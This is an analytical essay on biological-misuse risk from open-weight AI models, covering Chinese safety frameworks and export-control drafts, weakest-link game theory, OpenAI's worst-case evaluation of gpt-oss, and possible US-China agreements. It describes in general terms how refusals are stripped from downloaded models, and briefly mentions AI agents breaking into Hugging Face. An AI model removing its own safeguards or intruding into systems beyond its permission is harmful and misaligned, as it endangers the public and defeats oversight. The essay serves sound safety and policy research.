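Filtering training data only partly addresses the threat. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use hazardous biology in its prompt, and retrieval can put it there. A developer would also have to control which documents the model can look up, which it can't do for a downloaded copy. Filtering would still be worth doing, but none of the leading Chinese developers is known to have followed the advice to filter biology data.

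TC260 also warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but they find the proposed response unsatisfying. TC260 proposes only to assess more carefully how flaws spread from a base model to products built on it. That might help a company that adapts Qwen for its customers and inherits a weakness, but it would not stop someone from removing the safeguards on purpose.

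TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released a year later, is more direct. Its list of risks includes people removing, weakening or bypassing an open-source model's safeguards, and the difficulty of repairing every copy. TC260 also criticizes closed models because their rules are opaque, outsiders can't easily audit them and users can't adjust them, so it doesn't treat closing a model as a complete answer. It released the new edition under the CAC's guidance on 14 September, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface lists AI-assisted hacking first among the new dangers.

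#### From frameworks to standards

Framework 2.0 also introduced a way of grading risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after its publication, TC260 invited organisations to help turn this method into a formal standard, and a draft followed. China Briefing describes the draft standard as a common method for sorting AI applications, to which regulators could later attach binding duties. Such standards matter more because China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda.

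This method suits a hospital's diagnostic tool better than an open-weight model. A developer about to publish weights can measure how capable the model is, but can only guess who will use it and for what. If TC260 wants the grades to work for biology, it will probably need a rule for models with no fixed application, such as grading them by their most dangerous plausible use.

Other standards deal more directly with open models. The research firm China Policy reports that a voluntary standard on the wording and compatibility of open-source licences took effect in March 2025, and that a draft standard on technical requirements for open-source model platforms is under review. Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are helping to draft the platform standard. The licence standard makes models easier for companies to reuse, but has little bearing on whether a model is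 safe to release. The platform standard could do more for safety, for example by requiring hosting sites to take down copies of models altered to remove their refusals.

China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to the Hong Kong newspaper article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. It is the nearest thing to a binding standard for frontier models, but it is not about biological misuse. Beijing is willing to move from guidance to compulsion when it considers a risk pressing enough, and so far it has begun to do so for agents that escape human control but not for models that help make weapons.

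On 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, promised faster work on AI legislation, safety standards and ethical guidelines. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that the official Wang Ruomeng said the standards would cover models from development to operation. He also said developers must be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies.

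Wang gave no dates, and neither this report nor Ding and Anderson's account of the commission's position mentions biology. The disclosure duty could still be the most useful part because, if it covered test results, the commission could require Chinese developers to publish biological assessments, which almost none of them do now. But a duty to disclose known dangers might discourage companies from looking for them, unless the standards also made testing compulsory.

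### The October export draft

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 licence requirements. The public had until 15 November to comment. The list isn't final, but companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 since the day of the announcement.

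The bans include AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets, Ding and Anderson report. Leading language models fall under the licence requirement, which applies to their weights, source code, architecture and training methods. ChinaTalk describes three thresholds and says that passing any one of them is enough:

| Threshold | Chinese models past it in October 2026 |
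|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None; the largest used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| In the world's top ten on at least one measure | Depends on which rankings officials accept |

Press accounts differ on how the proposed export controls would treat models trained on "important data", a legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the controls apply to models that both pass a threshold and were trained on such data, so a very large model trained without it would need no licence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats training on such data as a separate reason for control.

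None of the thresholds measures danger. The first two measure size. The measures that count towards a top-ten place include training efficiency, the number of requests a model handles and its safety performance, so a model could need a licence because it performs unusually well on safety. GLM-5.2 had the highest score in Reflection's virology test but has well under 2 trillion parameters. A model like it would need a licence only if officials thought it ranked highly enough.

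Much of the open-weight release activity would escape serious review under the draft export controls. They exclude technology that is already public, so they would not cover the Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 weights in circulation. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the Commerce Ministry promises measures for new open-source work such as automatic licensing, which would let exports go ahead once a company has registered them. If officials apply this generously to large models, publishing weights would require little more than registration. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the comment period.

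It's also unclear when publishing weights counts as an export. The registration rules mostly cover sales, licences and changes of ownership, but the form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk also points out that exempting public technology gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. That would be bad for biological safety, since testing is likely to be the first thing a hurried company cuts.

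#### Safety measure or strategic control

The Commerce Ministry presents the draft as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said that technologies such as AI that writes and modifies malicious code on its own could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them. The harms the spokesperson described were attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. The 40 additions include five biomedical technologies, among them proprietary platforms for cell and gene therapy, but they treat biology as an industry to protect.

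Other observers think the government is protecting its lead. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards the hacking abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that by choosing AI, solar power and biotechnology, Beijing was signalling that it would not stand still despite steadier relations with the West. China also used the catalogue this way in 2020, when it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. ChinaTalk notes that the new registration rules would also cover deals like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore.

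A strategic motive explains more of the text than a safety motive does. The rules cover chip designs and solar modules and single out popular models, which a safety rule would have little reason to do. Applicants use the registration form to state who will receive the technology and what they will use it for. That information matters for both purposes, but ChinaTalk's description of the form includes nothing about how the model behaved in tests. The bans on hacking tools are easier to explain as safety measures. Both motives could be sincere, since Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

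For biological misuse, the design of the controls matters more than the motive behind them. Export controls do not stop people inside China from using a model, although an epidemic that started there could spread anywhere. They also do not cover hosted services, as Shivam reports, so a foreign user could still put biological questions to a Chinese model through an API. The draft would reduce biological risk mainly as a side effect, if companies decided that publishing their largest models was no longer worthwhile. Officials could use it to reduce that risk deliberately by making a licence conditional on a biological test of a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

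### Support for open weights, and Alibaba's exception

Beijing has strong reasons not to go that far. Open release has won Chinese companies users and recognition abroad, and on 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China. In November, Wang Ruomeng similarly promised both new safety standards and continued support for open development until 2030.

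Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might eventually "make the same calculation as the US" and decide that models with serious cyber and biosecurity risks are too dangerous to release, especially openly. He was referring to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. But that was a company's decision, and the most visible step away from open weights in China has also come from a company.

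By November, Alibaba had unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Ding and Anderson place this among several cautious releases that followed the export draft. The draft does give Alibaba a reason to keep its best models closed. In September the company announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far past the threshold, and selling access through an API would avoid the question of whether they need a licence. But Alibaba had already kept several earlier Max models closed before the draft existed. It may instead want to stop other hosting companies from selling its best models.

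Alibaba keeps control of the new model's safeguards, but that alone guarantees little. Alibaba's earlier Qwen 3.7 Max, accessed through the company's own API, revealed details more often than any other model in BioDisclose.

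## Why protection depends on the least protected model

Alibaba can keep its best Qwen model on its own servers, but an attacker who wants a model that nobody monitors can download one from Moonshot or Z.ai. This is a weakest-link problem. Economic research on how people are likely to behave in such problems suggests that the United States and China could each want to protect their models as long as the other does too, although commercial competition or a third producer could change that.

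### Minimum, sum and best effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the problem in 1983 with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, as Brooks recounts in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected.

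Flood protection on Anarchia is a public good, which everyone shares whether or not they helped provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer's short correction to the original paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), gives the island's rule as X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount everybody gets. Varian explains the possible rules in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using a city's walls as the example. The last column below applies them to biological threats.

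| Rule | Formula | City walls | Biological threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + … + xₙ | One wall, as strong as the total work put into it | A shared stockpile of protective equipment |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | One wall, which fails at its lowest point | Safeguards, if attackers can choose any model |
| Best shot | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | A vaccine that one laboratory develops for everyone |

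Varian shows that when protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride. Free riding makes no sense with a weakest link, because anyone who does less than the others lowers their own protection too. But nobody gains by doing more than the others, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the highest level that the group can sustain.

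*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on people who made their choices in turn. As the theory predicts, participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This is mildly encouraging for cooperation on AI, though governments have far more at stake than participants in an experiment and can't always see what the other side has done.

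### Applying the minimum to models

Let eᵢ be the effort an attacker needs to get dangerous biological help from model i, including the work of getting past its refusals and finding hardware to run it. If all the models are capable enough and the attacker can choose any of them, the effort needed is

E = min(e₁, …, eₙ).

Suppose there are three models, and measure effort in hours of skilled work. The numbers are illustrative.

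| | Model A | Model B | Model C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| A's developer raises its barrier a hundredfold | 4,000 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| C's developer raises its barrier a hundredfold instead | 40 | 10 | 200 | 10 |

A hundredfold improvement by model A's developer makes no difference to the attacker. The same improvement by model C's developer raises E, but only fivefold, because the attacker switches to model B.

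Each additional developer makes it more likely that at least one model is poorly protected. If each developer has a 90% chance of protecting its model well, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 35% with ten developers and 12% with twenty. Varian similarly finds that when parties' costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive.

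Published weights also make the minimum hard to raise. If people have already downloaded model C, their copies still take only 2 hours to misuse, or less once someone shares a version without its refusals. An agreement on safeguards can therefore mainly affect abilities that weakly protected open-weight models have yet to reach, and can do little about those they already have.

### When one side's safeguards still help

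The formula assumes that attackers consider every model, that the models are equally useful, and that they are all available at the same time. None of these assumptions is quite true, and each makes one developer's safeguards look less useful than they are. Hirshleifer's correction ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight, which allows for cases between the weakest link and the sum. In a pure weakest-link problem, the smallest has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. In practice, the other barriers probably have some weight too. The numbers in the following examples are again illustrative.

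Some attackers use whichever hosted service is most convenient. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who want harmful biological help, 40 try only an American chatbot they already use, 20 try only a Chinese one, and 40 compare models and pick the least protected. If the American company improves its safeguards to stop 90% of its harmful users instead of 20%, while the other models stop nobody, the number who get help falls from 92 to 64, a drop of 30%, with no change in any Chinese model.

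The drop in risk is smaller if the people who compare models are more dangerous. If each of them is ten times as likely to succeed as someone who doesn't compare models, the same improvement reduces total risk by only about 6%. Anthropic's cases from September 2026 included both kinds of user, a researcher who stayed with weaker Claude models and an operator who switched to more permissive ones.

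Varian also describes a contest between a defender and an attacker, in which each can put in more effort at some burden to itself. If that burden is small for the defender relative to what it stands to lose, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps trying. A hosted service can probably win this contest against someone acting on impulse, but it is less likely to win against a patient, well-funded group.

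Models also differ in ability, so the effort needed depends on what the attacker is trying to do. If a task requires ability c, only models with at least that much ability count:

E(c) = the smallest eᵢ among models with ability of at least c.

Suppose an old open-weight model has an ability of 4 and takes 1 hour to misuse, a new open-weight model has an ability of 6 and takes 2 hours, and a closed frontier model has an ability of 8 and takes 10 hours. The developer of the closed model then raises its barrier a hundredfold.

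| Ability the task requires | Models that can do it | E before | E after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All three | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | New open-weight model and closed model | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | Closed model only | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |

A safeguard on the world's best model is very effective for the hardest task, which only that model can help with, but useless for easier tasks that less protected models can also help with. The companies that make the best model can therefore protect everyone on their own if the most dangerous biological work requires that model, but not if it requires only the ability of last year's best model.

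#### How long a lead lasts

A closed developer can protect a new ability only until an open-weight model has it too, which takes roughly four to eight months according to official estimates of capability lag. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025), by a former lead of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, gives the earlier example of DeepSeek, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Claude Opus 4's lead in general ability lasted about eleven months at most, from May 2025 to April 2026.

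The lead lasts only until the fastest open-weight developer catches up. Suppose three such developers would reach a dangerous ability after 6, 8 and 14 months. If the fastest agrees to wait another 6 months, the lead grows by only 2 months, from 6 to 8, because the second developer still publishes on schedule. A delay by one Chinese company would therefore add little to the lead unless others also waited.

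Suppose ten people a year would attempt something that requires this ability, and the closed developer's safeguards stop 80% of them. With a lead of 6 months, the safeguards prevent four attempts, and with a lead of 8 months, between five and six. Once the lead ends, they prevent almost none, except among people who never look beyond the hosted service, and attackers who are willing to wait until then are only delayed.

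Governments can use that time to prepare. Brooks objects to the story of Anarchia, arguing that a resident who doesn't trust the neighbours could also build a dyke across the middle of the island to enclose their own land. On a square island with two owners, each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square. The inner dyke adds the length of one more side, so protecting yourself costs about half as much again. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines are a bit like an inner dyke, because they work whichever model the attacker used. The comparison is imperfect because an epidemic that starts behind someone else's dyke can still cross yours.

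Adler doubts that a lead is a strategy in itself, because developing a dangerous ability first doesn't stop another country from developing it soon afterwards. He thinks the world has to work out safe practices and then solve "the adoption problem", his term for getting every relevant developer to follow them.

### Assurance rather than a prisoner's dilemma

Whether two countries can solve that problem depends on what each gains by acting. Brooks reproduces a simple game, from a textbook by Hirshleifer and a co-author, that fits the United States and China well. Each country gives up 1 to protect its models, and gains 2 only if both countries protect theirs. Each cell of the table shows the result for the United States first and China second.

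| | China protects its models | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States protects its models** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **The United States does not** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If China protects its models, the United States gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by not doing so, so it has no reason to cheat. If China doesn't protect its models, the United States loses 1 by protecting its own, so it is better off doing nothing. The same is true for China. Two outcomes are stable, one in which both countries act and one in which neither does, and both countries prefer the first.

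Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) uses the term "coordination failure" for cases where the players end up in the worse of the two stable outcomes. If each government is sure that the other will act, neither needs a threat or a reward to keep its side of the deal. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, even complete trust doesn't help, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

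The larger a safeguard's downside, the more confident a country must be that the other will adopt it too. If the United States thinks there is a probability p that China will protect its models, protecting its own is worth 2p − 1 on average, which is positive when p is above one half. More generally, a safeguard that has a downside of c, and a benefit of b only if both countries adopt it, is worth adopting when p is greater than c/b. With a benefit of 2, a safeguard with a downside of 0.1 is worth adopting when p is above 5%, and one with a downside of 1.8 is worth adopting when p is above 90%.

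Filtering hazardous biology out of training data is probably one of the least burdensome safeguards, since it takes little extra computing power. Withholding a flagship model's weights is one of the most burdensome for a company whose business depends on openness. A government could therefore ask for filtering while it still distrusts the other side, and wait to ask for limits on publishing weights until it has better evidence of what the other side is doing.

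The table also understates the value of acting alone. If safeguards stop enough people on one country's own services to outweigh their downsides, that country should adopt them regardless of what the other does. Classifiers on hosted models may well meet this condition. The assurance problem mostly concerns open-weight models.

Players can build trust in a game like this. Varian shows that if one side moves first and the other can see its effort, the only equilibrium is the best one available, because the first mover knows that the other will match its effort up to the level the other wants for itself. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) suggests that each player commit in advance to matching the lowest effort among the others, so that nobody has to do more alone.

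Both methods depend on seeing what the other side does. An outside laboratory can download a new model and measure its refusals within days, but it can't easily check what the developer left out of the training data. Each government also knows much more about its own costs than about the other's. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* finds that weakest-link games with hidden costs have several equilibria and that even the best is inefficient. Beijing and Washington may each suspect the other of exaggerating what it gives up, and both may then do less than they would if they knew the truth.

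#### What commercial gain changes

So far, a country that doesn't protect its models gains nothing from the other's restraint. In reality, it might win customers. Suppose that a country which releases freely while the other holds back takes business worth g from it. If both release freely, these gains cancel out. The payoffs become:

| | China protects its models | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States protects its models** | 1, 1 | −1 − g, g |
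| **The United States does not** | g, −1 − g | 0, 0 |

Protecting models now pays only if p is at least (1 + g)/2, which rises quickly with g:

| Value of the business (g) | Confidence each side needs in the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 95% |
| More than 1 | No level is enough |

When g is greater than 1, each side does better by releasing freely, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer solves it. The two governments would need penalties for free release, or some way to reduce what each side loses by restraint.

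Companies are probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than governments are. A developer keeps most of the revenue and reputation from a popular release but suffers only a tiny share of the harm if someone uses the model to start an epidemic, while a government has to care about the whole country. Washington and Beijing might therefore agree easily on what they want and still have trouble with their own companies, unless they impose the same rule on all of them. The two-country table leaves out this difficulty because it treats each country as a single developer.

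#### What a third producer changes

A third producer could also undermine the agreement. Suppose a company outside both countries has a probability q of publishing an equally capable model with weak safeguards. If both countries protect their models, each now gets 2(1 − q) − 1 on average. This average falls from 1 to 0.5 if q is 25%, and to zero if q is 50%. At zero, the agreement isn't worth having even if the two countries trust each other completely.

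In late 2025, few capable open-weight models came from outside the United States and China. That suggests q is fairly low for models near the frontier. But q will probably rise for any given level of ability as training gets cheaper, so an agreement that starts with two countries would eventually have to include more.

### What OpenAI measured before releasing gpt-oss

Developers already consider each other's models when deciding whether to release their own. In the best-documented case, OpenAI judged in August 2025 that gpt-oss would add little to the biological help available from existing open-weight models.

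Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI reached that judgment. They considered an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, then trained it further, with web access, to be as capable as possible in biology.

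To find out whether the altered model reached the level that OpenAI calls High, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, they compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below High. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to see how much it added to what people could already download.

| Test | Expert reference | Altered gpt-oss against Chinese open-weight models | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
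|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Level with all three, within the margin of error | Lower |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Clearly better than all three | Lower |
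| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Varies | About 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 | About level |

OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss scored above the expert reference on the long questions but below it on both tests of troubleshooting experiments. The original model scored zero on the long questions because it refused them, although it refused few of the toxin-design requests in SPIKE-Bench.

Wallace and colleagues also report a discouraging result for data filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without those cuts. Filtering of this kind may be too mild, since O'Brien and colleagues saw a large effect when they filtered more thoroughly.

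#### How well the comparison holds up

OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, so it compared a worst-case version of its own model with the others as released. This makes the conclusion more cautious, because with the same training the Chinese models would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss would have appeared to add even less.

The study's troubleshooting results are less reassuring. Even before OpenAI altered it, gpt-oss was clearly better than all three Chinese models on this test. The questions came from protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online, so this test may be the closest of the five to the hands-on help that worries biosecurity experts most. An average across the five tests can hide an advance in troubleshooting ability.

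The comparison also leaves out how easy each model is to run. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 are much larger. If gpt-oss gives similar help on much cheaper hardware, it reduces the effort an attacker needs, even without scoring higher on tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only scores and that models could also differ in ease of use.

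The baseline changed while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Alibaba and Moonshot then released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that they were good enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished testing before those releases, its case for publishing gpt-oss would have been weaker, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

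At OpenAI's request, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed its methods and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. But OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decided that the model was below High. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured itself against a moving target, under its own rules and without outside oversight. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

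### Whether each release justifies the next

Marginal-risk reasoning is hard to fault for a single release. If an equally capable model with equally weak protection is already public, withholding a new one barely changes E, so the developer gives up the benefits of openness with little gain. In a weakest-link game, each player's best response is to match the lowest effort among the others, which is roughly what OpenAI did, but if every developer does this, nobody raises the lowest effort.

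The risk can also grow over time, because developers tend to treat an improvement of a few points as too small to matter. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and each developer is willing to publish a model that scores up to 4 points more than the best one available. After five releases the best score could be 60, and after ten it could be 80, even though no single release added more than 4 points.

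The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns that this process could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to boiling a frog and points out that developers don't use the same baseline. Some compare their models with human performance and others with competitors' models, so a developer that can choose its baseline can usually find one that makes its model look harmless.

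It is also unclear whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release soon. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), including them could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, and those expectations could prove correct.

Later American releases have relied on similar comparisons. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why the company published its Inkling models. The company trained copies to comply with harmful requests, had outside organisations test Inkling, and concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. When Reflection AI published Beam in November 2026, one of the models it used for comparison was gpt-oss-120b, whose own release had needed justifying 15 months earlier.

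DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would probably have released their later models whatever OpenAI had decided about gpt-oss, and they have done at least as much as OpenAI to raise the baseline. Marginal-risk reasoning mostly lets careful developers justify following less careful ones. If OpenAI had set itself a stricter marginal-risk test, there would have been one fewer open-weight model, but the best ones would have kept improving.

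Thinking Machines calls the finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues go further and say developers should assess absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level. OpenAI also applied an absolute limit by checking whether gpt-oss reached High. In the example above, a fixed ceiling of 60 would stop the sixth release no matter how capable the fifth was.

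But a ceiling has the same weakest-link problem as any other safeguard. If another developer publishes a model that scores 70, OpenAI no longer keeps that ability from attackers by staying below 60, and it loses users by doing so. A developer has a strong reason to respect a ceiling only while it expects other developers to do the same.

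## What Washington and Beijing have discussed and could agree on

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither government had announced a commitment on how companies should protect their models. The AI passages that the press quoted from their September statements don't mention biology or open weights, and neither does China's account of the November summit.

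### Three summits

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. American media reported that the two sides planned to discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, according to a Wire China article by Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The last topic is close to biological misuse of open-weight models, since a non-state actor could be a terrorist group or a lone attacker. Neither government confirmed the agenda. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

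They appear to have held the first round in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, which mentions no specific risk. Four days later, Xi met Trump at the White House. Xi said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). That could include biological weapons, but the account gives no examples.

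ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages each government published, which are nearly identical. Both announce a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by or in November. The American passage calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Neither passage contains any request to companies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

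The official statement most relevant to safeguards came from Bessent in early November. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. His quoted remarks don't mention biology. AFP lists bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries, but it doesn't quote an official from either government saying so.

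Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention testing before release.

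Trump's own position is unclear. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

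The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find this in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

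In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) also quotes him as saying that any AI-based attack comes from such models. That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. American negotiators who see unsafe models as a Chinese problem will also be reluctant to accept checks on American ones.

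It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Checking a model that anyone can download

Loke and Casper think open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for an agreement because researchers anywhere can inspect them and test whether they meet a standard. Unlike weapons inspectors, who need permission to enter a factory, a laboratory in Shanghai can download gpt-oss without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

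Testers of an open-weight model also know they have the same model as everyone else. With a closed model, the developer could give a foreign evaluator a safer version than it gives its customers, or change the model the day after the test. Anyone can identify a file of weights by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one number in the file does. If a developer published the hash of the model its own government had tested, the other government could confirm after release that the public had received the same model.

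The most obvious limit on these advantages is timing, because attackers can download a model as soon as a foreign laboratory can. A bad test result then shows that the developer has broken its promise, but nobody can recall the weights. Such tests can still influence the next release. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so a government that found a breach in one model could raise it before the developer finished the next.

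The weights also reveal very little about the training data, including what the developer removed from it.

Another difficulty is that the questions in biological tests are sensitive. If CAISI says a Chinese model answered too many of its private questions, Beijing can't check the claim without seeing the questions, which Washington has good reasons not to share. In most other fields, two governments that disagreed about a test could publish it.

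A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails a problem might still solve it if someone with better data or more patience worked on it. Two honest laboratories could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model file, depending on how hard each tried.

Finally, this kind of checking favours countries whose best models are closed. American evaluators can directly examine almost any leading Chinese model, while Chinese evaluators can do so only with open-weight American models such as gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer and Beam. They could not test the strongest Claude and GPT models this way unless the agreement gave outsiders some access to them. Alibaba has already kept its latest flagship closed, and if a developer responded to the agreement by doing the same with its next model, foreign testers would be unable to examine that model too.

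### What an agreement could contain

Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group rather than a treaty. Experts from both countries would meet regularly, with input from the leading developers, and their work could grow into shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. Loke and Casper don't specify what the standards would require. Standards for biology could plausibly have five components.

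| Component | Who would act | What the other side could check | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for releasing weights | Governments set it, developers apply it | Whether a published model exceeds it | Which abilities each government fears, and results for unreleased models |
| Common tests | Government institutes or laboratories they trust | Whether both sides rank the same models alike | Test questions, if the two sides share them |
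| Filtering of training data | Developers, before training | How much the model knows, but not what the developer removed | Data sources and lists of hazardous papers |
| Staged release | Developers and hosting companies | The dates, and the model's behaviour at each stage | Unreleased weights, if foreign testers receive them |
| Warnings | Governments, using reports from companies | Whether a named model is dangerous, but not whether the other side has kept quiet | Intelligence sources, users' identities and unfixed weaknesses |

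#### A threshold for releasing weights

Under a shared threshold, neither country would let its companies publish the weights of a model that gives more than a certain amount of biological help. The expert reference score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, an obvious choice, would be too low because all 13 open-weight models in Reflection's tests beat it. To have much effect, the threshold would have to be above what people can already download and below what the best closed models can do.

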